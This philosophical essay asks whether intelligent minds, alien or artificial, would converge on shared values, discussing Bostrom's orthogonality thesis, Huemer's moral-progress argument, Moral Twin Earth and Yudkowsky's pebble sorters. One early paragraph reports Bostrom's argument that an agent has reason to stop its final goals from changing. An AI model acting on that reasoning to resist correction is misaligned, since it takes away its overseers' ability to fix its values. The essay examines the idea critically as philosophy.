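The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this possibility to argue that a mind could be far more intelligent than any human without sharing our values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a mind, however clever or stupid, could in principle have "more or less any final goal" (his term for a terminal value). His examples are artificial minds that want only to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

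The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, so Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays could be extremely intelligent.

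Bostrom finds support for the orthogonality thesis in Hume's view of motivation but doesn't rely on that view. Even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a mind might be very good at planning without ever acquiring them. The thesis is even compatible with moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, since an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand them. The thesis therefore doesn't refute Kant or Parfit, who made claims about fully rational beings. Bostrom argues that a being can be extremely capable without being rational in their sense.

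In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, but he argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

We can't infer from either version which values are likely. Bostrom says that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. He also expects evolved aliens to be less strange than artificial minds. Such aliens would probably have motives connected with food, injury, disease and reproduction, and members of a social species might resent free riders and care about their reputation. A species that wants only to count sand is therefore possible but very unlikely to evolve. The hive species is much more plausible, because selection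 could produce its concern for colonies.

Recent work on whether superintelligent minds would find moral truths remains speculative. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) considers how a conscious artificial superintelligence might judge humans, without assuming that greater intelligence makes a mind more moral. Van Belle proposes several principles that such minds might follow and gives each a subjective level of confidence, because there is no empirical evidence for any of them. He has low confidence that morality improves as consciousness increases, but high confidence that the moral views of such minds would vary more than humans' do, with extremes both better and worse than we can imagine.

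Greater intelligence might even make a species less willing to reconsider its values. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent them from changing. If a colony foresaw that thinking about its workers' pain would make it care less about colonies, it might decide not to think about that pain. Humans often let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those values are. A hive species that was equally unsure of its own values would have more reason to listen to human arguments.

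## What human moral progress shows about other species

Humans are the only species whose moral views we can follow over thousands of years, so their history is our nearest thing to a test of whether intelligent beings come to agree. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies worldwide have been adopting liberal values, and that the truth of these values best explains the trend. If he is right, we might expect other intelligent species to move in the same direction, wherever they started.

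Liberals in Huemer's broad sense regard people as moral equals, respect the dignity of each individual, and oppose gratuitous violence and coercion. He argues:

1. Over the centuries, societies across the world have moved towards liberal values on many different issues.
2. Genetic evolution can't explain this.
3. Culture can't explain it without assuming a series of large coincidences.
4. If liberal values are true and humans have some ability to recognise moral truths, this is the change we should expect.
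5. So the change is evidence that liberal values are true.

### How strong the trend is

Huemer cites estimates that in societies without states, 10 to 30 per cent of people were killed by other people. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages. Aristotle approved of wars to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer thinks Genghis Khan would most likely have had a Gandhi killed for protesting against him, whereas the British gave up India partly because they had a conscience.

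Some of these figures show changes in conduct rather than in values. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, points out that the US murder rate has halved since the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder more than they did then. Police and courts have become better at preventing murder.

The history of equality is also less straightforward than Huemer suggests. Cofnas, citing the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, reports that no known group of nomadic foragers lets one man give orders to another, and that all share the meat of large animals. Our ancestors probably lived like this for a very long time. Steep hierarchies returned with farming, because farmers could feed armies that wiped out or absorbed the foragers around them. Modern equality is therefore partly a return to an older arrangement. But foragers seldom treated other groups as equals,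 and many were almost constantly at war with their neighbours.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also thinks the trend is weaker than Huemer claims, and that selective examples and a Western point of view make it look stronger. He still accepts that there has been a general shift over the last two centuries and that it needs explaining.

### How moral truth could spread

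Huemer thinks early societies were as badly wrong about morality as they were about astronomy, because emotion, custom and self-interest misled them. But some people in every society are slightly less biased. They rarely see the whole truth, since it is hard to think far beyond one's own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. These people tend to be thoughtful and influential, so they improve their society's values a little, and the next reformers start from there.

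Huemer explains abolition with three claims: slavery was unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. On his account, these together made abolition likely, and injustice does not have to cause anything.

The weak point in Huemer's argument is the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Thoughtful and influential people have also led their societies in the wrong direction. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers supported the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. A philosopher in an ancient empire could also have used Huemer's reasoning to conclude that hierarchy was correct, since it had been replacing equality almost everywhere for thousands of years. Huemer would answer that hierarchy spread by conquest rather than by argument. That is a good answer, but it makes his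 case depend on what caused the liberal trend.

### Whether the agreement is a coincidence

Huemer's case against a genetic explanation is mostly convincing. If liberal values had always helped people reproduce, they should have become common long before recorded history. If they never did, evolution may explain why people used to be illiberal, but not why they stopped. And if they have only recently begun to help, the change has been too quick for natural selection to explain. Racism did not decline from the 1960s because racists began having fewer children, for example. Hopster accepts this but denies that it counts against antirealists such as Street, who never claimed that selection fixed our detailed moral judgements.

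Culture changes faster than genes, but Huemer thinks a cultural explanation leaves open why so many cultures changed in the same way. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but this would not explain why women got the vote or why judges gave up torture. All these changes fit a single moral outlook, and Huemer doubts that they happened together by chance.

Hopster replies that these moral changes were not separate events. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. American revolutionaries inspired French ones, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations and adopted it in 1948, soon after a war that had shown all of them what a violent and racist government could do. Many countries were also becoming richer, better educated and more industrial,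 and had to find ways for large numbers of strangers to cooperate.

The timing of abolition supports Hopster. People had argued against slavery long before it ended. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who concludes from historical sources that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. Huemer could reply that people see an injustice more clearly once they no longer depend on it. This is plausible, but then economic change explains when people changed their minds, and it is hard to see what moral truth adds to the prediction.

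Huemer also doubts that antirealists can explain how people came to think that outsiders count, since logic alone does not lead to that conclusion. Hopster's explanation is that people feel pressure to treat like cases alike. Someone who condemns dog fighting but buys factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference or change one of these attitudes. But she could become consistent by ceasing to object to dog fighting, and Hopster admits that consistency has sometimes made societies less inclusive. He thinks experience helps determine whether they become more or less inclusive. The Nazi period, for example, turned many Europeans against racism. But a species that did not care what happened to the victims might draw only military lessons from the same period.

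### Pressure, fashion and fear

People can also come to agree without being persuaded by argument, as the Mormons did about polygamy and Sherif's subjects did about the spot of light. Hassan observes that more and more people use the same phones and wear the same trainers, and people don't take this as evidence that they have discovered a truth. Christianity spread through Scandinavia between the eighth and twelfth centuries partly because Christians were rich and because conversion helped the Danes stay independent of the Germans. Non-Muslims under Islamic rule could avoid a special tax by converting.

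These examples do not explain why so many changes favoured equality. Hassan takes a possible explanation from Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that the weak had unconsciously invented the morality of equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong and take revenge on them. Every hierarchy has people at the bottom, so such values would appeal to many people in any hierarchical society. Hassan does not claim that Nietzsche was right, but he thinks the mere possibility of such an explanation is enough to block the inference to moral truth. This seems too weak an objection, because Huemer claims only that his explanation is the best available. A rival explanation has to be about as good as his to undermine that claim, and Nietzsche's is hard to check.

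### Self-interest

Cofnas offers a rival explanation that is simpler and easier to check. Most people have never liked being bullied, robbed or killed. When they gain enough power to resist, they demand better treatment for themselves, and others copy them. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries had not already applied equality to slaves and women if they had recognised it as a moral truth. Their behaviour looks more like self-interest.

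Self-interest explains why oppressed people make demands more easily than it explains why others support those demands. To explain that support, Cofnas relies on empathy, which people feel most strongly for those they know, and on the effects of peace. As violence becomes rarer, people find it more shocking, and a public that used to watch burnings at the stake begins to object even to private hangings. Like Street, he thinks selection can explain such feelings without any moral truths. A realist could reply that we detect the wrongness of suffering through empathy, but would need an independent argument for this.

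Cofnas's account also fits the limits of the trend. In a 2017 survey, 57 per cent of likely US voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, which makes up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. People who had discovered that everyone matters equally would presumably be more generous. Huemer can reply that moral progress isn't finished.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of Cofnas's history but draws a different conclusion. Arvan argues that if moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends in the long run, and liberal societies serve those ends better, then people who pursued their interests were also discovering moral truths. Arvan calls this a form of realism, but these truths depend on what people want, so the view is closer to constructivism than to the realism Huemer defends.

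Philosophers in this tradition disagree about the mechanism. David Gauthier thought that rational people would accept fair constraints to avoid the damage that unrestrained markets do. Arvan thinks that people who cannot foresee their own future do best to obey rules against theft, lying and murder, because breaking them so often ends in disaster. These are claims about why people change their behaviour, so historians and psychologists can test them. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders may profit from oppression all their lives. This is a serious gap for predicting how one species will treat another, because creatures as weak as the ones Hume imagined could never revolt.

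### Security and threat

Huemer also considers whether the same genes could make people illiberal in hard times and liberal in good ones. He objects that aristocrats were safe and rich but oppressed everyone else, and that humans lived in poor societies for so long that they could not have evolved genetic instructions for living in rich ones.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell develop a theory of this kind that largely avoids the second objection. As Cofnas summarises their view, strangers could be dangerous to our ancestors, because they might bring disease, compete for food, attack, or undermine the group's customs, but they might also bring trade and mates. Selection therefore favoured people who could respond to signs of danger or safety. People develop an exclusive morality, which gives outsiders little weight, where outsiders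 seem threatening, and can develop a more inclusive one where life is safe. This could evolve without any ancestor living in a rich society, because it only required that some groups did not threaten each other.

Cofnas objects that the theory leaves out much of moral progress. Men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men saw them as a dangerous and infectious tribe. Huemer's aristocrats pose a similar problem. Security seems to make wider concern possible without ensuring that anyone will feel it. The theory better explains why animals, which cannot protest or vote, have gained sympathy in many prosperous countries.

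If Buchanan and Powell are right, human moral progress depends on a flexibility that other species may lack. In a hypothetical species of nest-builders whose neighbours always carried deadly parasites, friendliness to strangers would never have been an advantage, so the capacity for it would not have evolved. Becoming rich and safe would not widen their concern or make them more willing to listen to arguments. They might still keep treaties out of prudence, and an argument might still move them if it appealed to something they already cared about.

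Other species might respond to security differently from humans. One whose ancestors survived long winters by huddling with strangers might become more inclusive in hardship and more selfish in times of plenty. Another, whose ancestors never met a dangerous outsider, might care widely about others even when threatened, which would make it friendly to outsiders but easy to conquer. For humans, a first meeting with aliens could present nearly every sign of danger on Buchanan and Powell's list, so it might make them less inclusive just when they had to decide how to treat another species.

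### What each explanation predicts

All these explanations fit the recent trend, but they lead to different predictions about where it should appear, what would stop it and what we should expect from other species.

| Explanation | Where liberal values should spread | What should stop or reverse them | What to expect of other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Among careful thinkers first, even against their own interests | Bias and poor reasoning | Similar values in any species that reasons well for long enough |
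| Shared conditions and contact | Among societies that trade, industrialise and copy one another | Isolation, or new problems that other norms solve better | Similar values only where species face similar problems or influence each other |
| Pressure and conformity | Wherever powerful or admired societies hold them | The rise of an illiberal power | No particular values |
| Self-interest and empathy | Among groups that gain power, then among people they know | The majority losing power | Equality among those who can resist, and little for others unless the species has empathy |
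| Enlightened self-interest | Wherever oppression costs the oppressors more than it brings them | A lasting monopoly of force | Fair terms among beings who need or fear one another |
| Security | Wherever war, disease and scarcity recede | Renewed threat, even if the arguments stay the same | Wider concern only in species with a similar flexible response |

No explanation in the table fits all the evidence. The long delay before abolition suggests that economic conditions mattered. Hopster adds that moral views have tended to change when excluded groups joined the debate, whereas Huemer's comparison with science would lead us to expect discoveries by small circles of experts. Concern for animals is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Moral truth is the hardest explanation to test, because its defenders can blame any reversal on bias. Since several other explanations predict the trend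 toward liberal values without assuming moral truth, the trend is at best weak evidence that those values are true.

### Two hundred countries, one species

Even a much stronger trend would come from a single species, as Curry's 60 societies do. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases. Some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

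Copying can greatly weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose a society left to itself has an even chance of adopting some value for reasons unrelated to its truth. The chance that twenty societies would all adopt it independently is about one in a million. If one society decides for itself and the other nineteen copy it, the chance that all twenty adopt the value is one in two. Even isolated human societies share a psychology, which can also produce agreement. If human nature gives each society a 95 per cent chance of adopting the value, twenty isolated societies would all adopt it about 36 per cent of the time, whether or not the value was correct.

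The Americas are the best natural experiment humans have, because their inhabitants had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. They too took up farming and built states with kings, wars of conquest and forced labour. So the clearest case of separate human societies reaching the same arrangements is a case of hierarchy, and the worldwide move towards liberalism came only after contact. This leaves Huemer without an independent case of societies becoming liberal. It doesn't refute him, because he expects societies to make bad mistakes at first, and the separate history of the Americas ended before anyone could see where it would lead.

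Species as different as the bee-like and lion-like ones would provide better evidence if they reached the same value before they met. The evidence would be stronger still if they had to give something up to hold that value, and if their records showed that arguments had persuaded them before their interests or living conditions changed. We could learn more from two or three such species than from two hundred countries. An old, secure and well-informed species that had considered the arguments but still farmed its weaker neighbours would be evidence against Huemer's view.

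Contact would soon spoil this evidence, because two species that talk can persuade, flatter or frighten each other into agreement. The archive of a dead civilisation would therefore be more useful here than long contact with a living one.

### Whether older civilisations would be better

In *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, Ćirković and Katić (2022) argue that humans have a moral duty to search for extraterrestrials, because the ones we find are likely to be our moral superiors and could teach us. They call such beings post-persons, who reason correctly about morality and always act on their conclusions. After a referee called this definition too strict, they allowed that post-persons might only need to do both more reliably than humans.

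They give two reasons to expect such beings. First, half of all Earth-like planets are probably at least 2 billion years older than ours, and they think older civilisations will tend to be wiser. Second, if warlike species tend to destroy themselves, most of the survivors should be morally advanced.

A planet's age is weak evidence that its inhabitants are morally advanced. An old planet may have produced a civilisation only recently, or never. Human morals also didn't reliably improve with time, if farming replaced the equality of foragers with thousands of years of kings and slaves.

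The filter is more promising. Suppose violent species each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying themselves every century, and peaceful ones a 0.1 per cent chance. After 100,000 years, about 37 per cent of the peaceful species would remain, but only about one in 23,000 of the violent ones. If we met a species that old, we could be fairly sure it had learned to control its weapons.

However, a species could have kept its yearly risk of destroying itself low in several ways. A dictatorship that watched everyone, a colony of clones and a morally good society might all keep the risk equally low, and the filter would not distinguish between them. It would also stop working once a species had spread to many stars, since no single war could then destroy it. Ćirković and Katić's argument requires the survivors to reason correctly about morality, but passing the filter shows only that they avoided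 killing themselves. For example, Yudkowsky's Babyeaters could pass it while still eating their children.

Katić's later work is more cautious. In *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, Rakić and Katić (2025) consider all four combinations of higher or lower intelligence and morality. They think less intelligent beings would pose little danger because they would be unlikely to find us. Beings who were more intelligent but morally worse would be the greatest danger, and humans could do little to protect themselves. They don't estimate how likely each combination is, so their paper doesn't support the claim that older civilisations will probably be morally better.

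Rakić and Katić are most hopeful about beings superior to us in both respects. They expect such beings to have extended moral concern to creatures like us, as humans have gradually extended it to slaves, women and animals. This generalizes from one species to all. Rakić and Katić also allow that such beings might sacrifice humans for their own interests, which is hard to reconcile with calling them morally superior unless the correct morality gives humans much less weight than humans give themselves.

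## Whether species with different values disagree or talk past each other

Suppose humans meet an alien species and start translating its language. One word seems to mean "good". The aliens praise each other with it, teach their young to pursue whatever it applies to, and seem ashamed when they fall short. But they apply it to things humans consider pointless or cruel. In Yudkowsky's story, the Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means eating children.

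A human who tells such an alien "that isn't good" may be contradicting it, or the two may mean different things by "good". Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, give an example: Jones says that the national president is a crook, and Smith says that the national president is not. If they mean different countries, both can be right. If humans and aliens are in the same position, a human who calls the alien's values mistaken has misunderstood the alien, and there may be no single thing for the two species to converge on.

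### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Their language happens to have the word "good", which both they and the missionary use as their most general word for commending things. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average.

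In Hare's example, a missionary and a group of cannibals both use "good" to commend people, but they commend different kinds of people. Hare thought the two sides would understand each other well. When the missionary calls a meek man good, the cannibals know that he is commending the man, and only his choice surprises them. If "good" named a quality, as "red" does, they would mean different things by it, and the missionary would not be contradicting them. Hare concluded that "good" is used mainly to commend, so people who commend opposite things really disagree.

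Hare also thought this was how to avoid relativism. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare*, he accepted that people in different cultures have different reasons for their moral statements, and that relativism would follow if only those reasons counted. But moral judgements in every culture also prescribe actions, and apply to anyone in the same situation. The missionary can therefore ask a cannibal whether he would still commend scalping if the scalp were his own. A cannibal who sincerely says yes has answered the question, and Hare admitted that such fanatics were possible.

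Philippa Foot thought Hare had left out what morality is about. As Mary Midgley recounts in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, Hare held that a man's moral principles are simply the universal principles he acts on. Foot replied that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if someone always obeyed it and expected others to. She suggested that moral principles have to be serious and to concern human good and harm. "Human" is too narrow, since aliens who had never met us could still care about good and harm to one another. But some restriction of this kind seems reasonable, and it would mean that a species whose only principles were about paving stones had no moral principles.

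### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons aimed their thought experiment at realists who think moral facts are natural facts of the kind science studies. These realists borrowed a theory of meaning from work on words like "water". In the 1970s Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a liquid with a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ because that is the liquid they have always dealt with. If we say "water is H2O" and they say "water is not H2O", we don't seem to disagree.

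The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that "good" works in much the same way. Horgan and Timmons argue that this leads to trouble:

1. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word, meaning the one that causes what we say about goodness to become roughly true over time.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates the use of "good".
3. So the word refers to one property here and another there, like "water".
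4. So when we call something good and they deny it, we do not contradict each other.
5. But we plainly would be contradicting each other, so the theory is wrong.

Like us, the inhabitants in the thought experiment use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, as *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes. They also reason about wellbeing and usually act on their conclusions. But a different moral theory fits their usage. For example, ours might fit a theory on which right acts are those with the best results, while theirs fits a theory of strict duties. Horgan and Timmons trace the difference to emotions, since Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Evolution could easily produce two species that differed in this way.

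Suppose that breaking a promise would spare two strangers a painful illness. We say breaking it is right, and they say it isn't. On Boyd's theory, both statements are true. Visitors arguing about "water" would stop once they learned some chemistry. But Horgan and Timmons think visitors arguing about promises would continue even after they knew exactly how each side used its words. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties meaning so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements count as misunderstandings. They lean toward non-cognitivism, on which people can disagree by having opposed commitments.

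A naturalist might answer that both words refer to whatever all of us would value after ideal reflection. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) objects that agents with different starting points could still reach different coherent moralities, and that no natural fact seems to favour ours over theirs.

However, Twin Earthlings are so like us that we may feel we disagree with them because we both care about wellbeing, rather than because we both use "good" to guide action. To test which explanation is right, we need to consider a species whose word for "good" guides everything it does but has nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing.

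### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that wants only to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. Its members eat, mate and trade in order to sort. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work out that they approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles. Three thousand years ago, their leader Biko built a heap of 91, and his followers copied it. Later generations came to feel that 91 was incorrect and scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original heap of gemstones. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime, though the species never puts it this way.

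The pebble sorters have what Hare asked for, since they have a general word of commendation and live by it. They even have something like moral progress, as richer and better-educated generations agree about heaps that their ancestors fought over. A few cynical philosophers, the Heap Relativists, maintain that opinion has only drifted. They are mistaken, because the fact that 91 is not prime does not depend on opinion.

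Yudkowsky concludes that humans and pebble sorters do not disagree about what is right. He uses "p-right" for what the pebble sorters' "right" refers to. Humans can agree that a heap of 19 is p-right and a heap of 38 is not. A well-informed pebble sorter could likewise agree that torture is wrong and be as unmoved by that as we are by the fact that 38 is not prime. On this account, the pebble sorters are indifferent to rightness, not mistaken about it.

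He denies that this makes him a relativist. He uses "right" as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing even when we describe circumstances in which people would use it differently. Human values explain why "right" refers to what it does, but it does not mean "whatever humans value". On this view, if someone altered every human to love murder, murder would still be wrong, and the altered humans would be using "right" to refer to something else. Humans can also be wrong about what their own values imply, just as Biko was wrong about 91.

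Yudkowsky also denies that "right" could mean whatever everyone can be brought to accept. He imagines five people who find a pie in the woods. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. If "fair" meant only what everyone can be persuaded to call fair, people would have no particular claim to persuade each other of. The word must already mean something, and its meaning does not change because Dennis refuses to agree.

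### Shared role or shared subject

Hare and Yudkowsky have different views of what makes two words translations of each other. Hare thinks the words must play the same role in guiding action, so a pebble sorter who says that only heaps matter contradicts us. Yudkowsky thinks they must pick out the same things, so the pebble sorter's word means something like "prime", and we don't disagree about which numbers are prime.

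In *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, Yudkowsky defends his view by arguing that differences in behavior amount to moral disagreement only between beings that process moral arguments. He thinks the pebble sorters are not such beings. He compares them to hot air, which rises while humans fall without disagreeing with them, and to a fox, which eats a rabbit without first concluding that it should. Tim Tyler, whose comment had prompted the essay, replied that agents with different goals can still argue over how to divide resources, as people argue over borders and oil.

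The comparison with hot air suits foxes better than pebble sorters. Pebble sorters have philosophers, change their minds when they see a good argument, and think sorting is the only justified reason to eat. They reach conclusions about how to live, but they have no interest in welfare. Foot and Hare disagreed about whether that makes such conclusions non-moral.

Yudkowsky's account also implies that two humans whose deepest values differ are talking past each other, because "right" names what each speaker's values pick out. Yet if two such people had argued about abortion for years, knew all the facts, and would never change their minds however long they reflected, most of us would say that they disagree. Yudkowsky can reply that nearly all humans share enough underlying values for the word to name the same thing, but this is an empirical claim, and Smith's two careful philosophers who never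 come to agree are a reason to doubt it.

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people cannot both be right, from disagreement in attitude, where they cannot both get what they want. Humans who want to keep a mountain and pebble sorters who want to break it up certainly disagree in attitude, but it is much less clear that they hold conflicting beliefs about what is kind, just or harmful. The hive species that counts only colonies is closer to Moral Twin Earth. Its members and humans both ask whose good matters and give different answers, so it is more natural to say that one side is wrong.

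Two sides can also disagree while meaning different things. In 2013 David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued that many disputes are partly about how to use a word. People who argue over whether a racehorse can be an athlete may know the same facts, but they care about the answer because athletes win honours. Humans and Twin Earthlings who had to write a shared law against "wrong" acts would have a similar reason to argue. If they lived far apart and had no common institutions, they would have much less to settle.

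### Magnets and intuitions

Realists can say that humans and Twin Earthlings contradict each other if something besides usage fixes what "right" refers to. David Lewis suggested that some properties are easier to refer to because they mark real divisions in the world. People who sometimes mistook pyrite for gold were still referring to gold, since the element is a far more natural category than gold-or-pyrite. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used this idea, known as reference magnetism, to answer Horgan and Timmons in 2016. If moral rightness is a property of this kind, both planets' words for "right" can refer to it even though the inhabitants use them differently. At least one side then has false beliefs about rightness.

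Realists would have to show that rightness marks a natural division. Usage also sometimes outweighs naturalness in determining what a word means. For example, a community that applied "red" to a slightly different range of shades would mean something slightly different by it. Even if naturalness gives moral words the same reference on Earth and Moral Twin Earth, it probably doesn't do so for us and the pebble sorters, because their word fits the primes almost perfectly and being prime is about as natural as a category can be.

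In *Normative Reference Magnets*, J. R. G. Williams (2018) explains the same stability through interpretation. Roughly, the correct interpretation of people's concepts is the one that makes those people most reasonable. If a concept leads people to blame others for certain acts and to avoid those acts themselves, they come out most reasonable when the concept is interpreted as referring to what is really wrong. Williams openly relies on assumptions about what is reasonable, so an alien philosopher with different assumptions could use the same method to show that human words refer to the alien's morality.

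Other philosophers doubt that the thought experiment shows anything about meaning. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) argues that speakers' judgements about their own language are good evidence of what its words mean, because they have learned to use it. But English speakers have never learned Twin English, so their feeling that its "right" translates ours is not expert testimony. Putnam's case is less open to this objection, because we can use it to ask whether our own word "water" would apply to XYZ.

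*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that some critics go further and advise realists to accept that the two sides do not disagree. Horgan and Timmons have defended their intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them. Dowell's objection seems to me harder to answer, and it applies with more force to aliens, whose languages would be much less like English than Twin English is. But it applies equally to anyone who feels sure that humans and pebble sorters do *not* disagree.

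### Which concepts to use

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem that remains even if we know what everyone means. Eklund restates it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). Suppose I know that I ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, where "ought*" expresses an alternative concept that could guide action in place of ours. I can't do both, so which should I do?

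Asking whether I should follow our concept of "ought" or the other concept gets a trivial answer. If "should" expresses our concept, I should follow ours, and if it expresses the other, I should follow that one. A human who asks whether to care about rightness or p-rightness, the pebble sorters' counterpart, learns just as little, since it is right to care about rightness and p-right to care about p-rightness. Yudkowsky is content with this. He thinks we should choose the human perspective because it is right, and expects pebble sorters to choose theirs because it is p-right.

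Many realists want more than this because, as Drake (2020) explains in a review of Eklund's book, they are moved by the thought that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting. Eklund calls them ardent realists. They think there is a further question about which concepts to use, but that question is hard to state without using one of the competing concepts. Eklund explores the idea that a concept's role in guiding action fixes what it refers to. Any two concepts with the same role would then refer to the same thing, so no one could know both that they ought to do one thing and that they ought* to do another. This would support Hare's verdict within a realist view, but we would need to know how a role could pick out one set of actions when beings whose concepts share that role apply them so differently.

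Better theories of language may not remove the problem. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the truths that each side expresses in its moral words. The visitor still has to decide which side's truths to act on.

### What depends on the answer

Whether the species disagree or talk past each other, humans could argue aliens out of their values only by appealing to something the aliens cared about. If Hare is right, the two species share a question to argue about, but a consistent fanatic can keep giving the other answer. If Yudkowsky is right, humans can correct a pebble sorter about a heap of 1,957 pebbles, but proving that torture is wrong would not motivate it. Yudkowsky thinks that some evolved species, perhaps most, do some right things, because compassion may be a common adaptation.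 Humans could argue with such species about suffering, whatever their word for "good" meant.

The distinction matters more when someone uses "they are wrong" to justify an action. Suppose pebble sorters want to demolish an inhabited city for its stone. On either view, humans can say that this would be wrong and that the inhabitants' lives are a reason to stop it. But someone who wanted to rewrite the pebble sorters' minds for their own good might claim to be correcting a mistake and giving them the answer they were looking for. If their question was always about primes, that claim is false, because the rewriting would replace their question with a different one.

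The pebble sorters also complicate the evidence from moral progress. Their views converged because they were slowly discovering facts about numbers, which do not depend on anyone's attitudes, but no other species has to care about those facts. If "right" works as Yudkowsky thinks, Huemer could be correct that humans have been discovering moral truths for centuries, but that would give us no reason to expect aliens to share our values. Two species could each learn the whole truth about what its own word refers to and still want to do completely different things with a planet.

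Translators could also create agreement by accident. Suppose a linguist translates an alien word as "good" only if the aliens apply it to roughly what humans call good. That linguist would find that every species with a word for "good" largely agrees with us, and would report that the pebble sorters have a word for "prime" but no morality. Another linguist, who looked for the word that guides what the pebble sorters do, would report that they have a morality about pebbles. Both could have watched the same behaviour, so comparing what two species pursue for its own sake, and what they give up for it, is a better way to tell whether their values have converged than counting the sentences on which they seem to agree.

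## What makes a value imposed or chosen

If humans rewired the pebble sorters to care about welfare instead of primes, the pebble sorters would hold a value someone else had picked for them. But they never chose to care about primes either. Humans also got their first values from evolution, parents and neighbours before they could weigh any. Copp (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without a culture, a family and friends to shape us, we might have had no values at all.

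Nobody is the sole author of their values, so a being doesn't lose that status when another agent supplies them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomous people need not be the ultimate source of their values, but they must be able to assess them critically. Someone who carefully rewired a being's values could leave that ability intact. The altered pebble sorters could examine their new concern for welfare as thoroughly as they used to examine heaps, and they would probably approve of it. What is wrong with their situation must therefore lie in either how they now regard their values or how they came to have them.

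### Endorsing a desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt took the first approach in a 1971 essay. He described an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him. Frankfurt says this addict can claim that he is driven to the drug by "a force other than his own", in a passage quoted in Pomona College's notes on the essay. He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins.

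*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out this account, on which a desire is mine if I want it to lead me to act and have no higher desire to stop wanting this, even if I never chose the desire. A pebble sorter who loves sorting, and is glad to be moved by that love, has made the love its own. Scanlon mentions a related possibility, that desires are truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, not because we freely adopted them.

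But a manipulator can implant the approval along with the desire. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, holding that if someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, then as far as his responsibility for acting on it goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted by Mele, 2025, in *Moral Responsibility*). On this view, pebble sorters who resented the pity a clumsy operation gave them could disown it. If a more thorough operation also removed the resentment, the pity would count as theirs. Yet most of us would think the thorough operation had imposed more on them.

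### Ann and Beth

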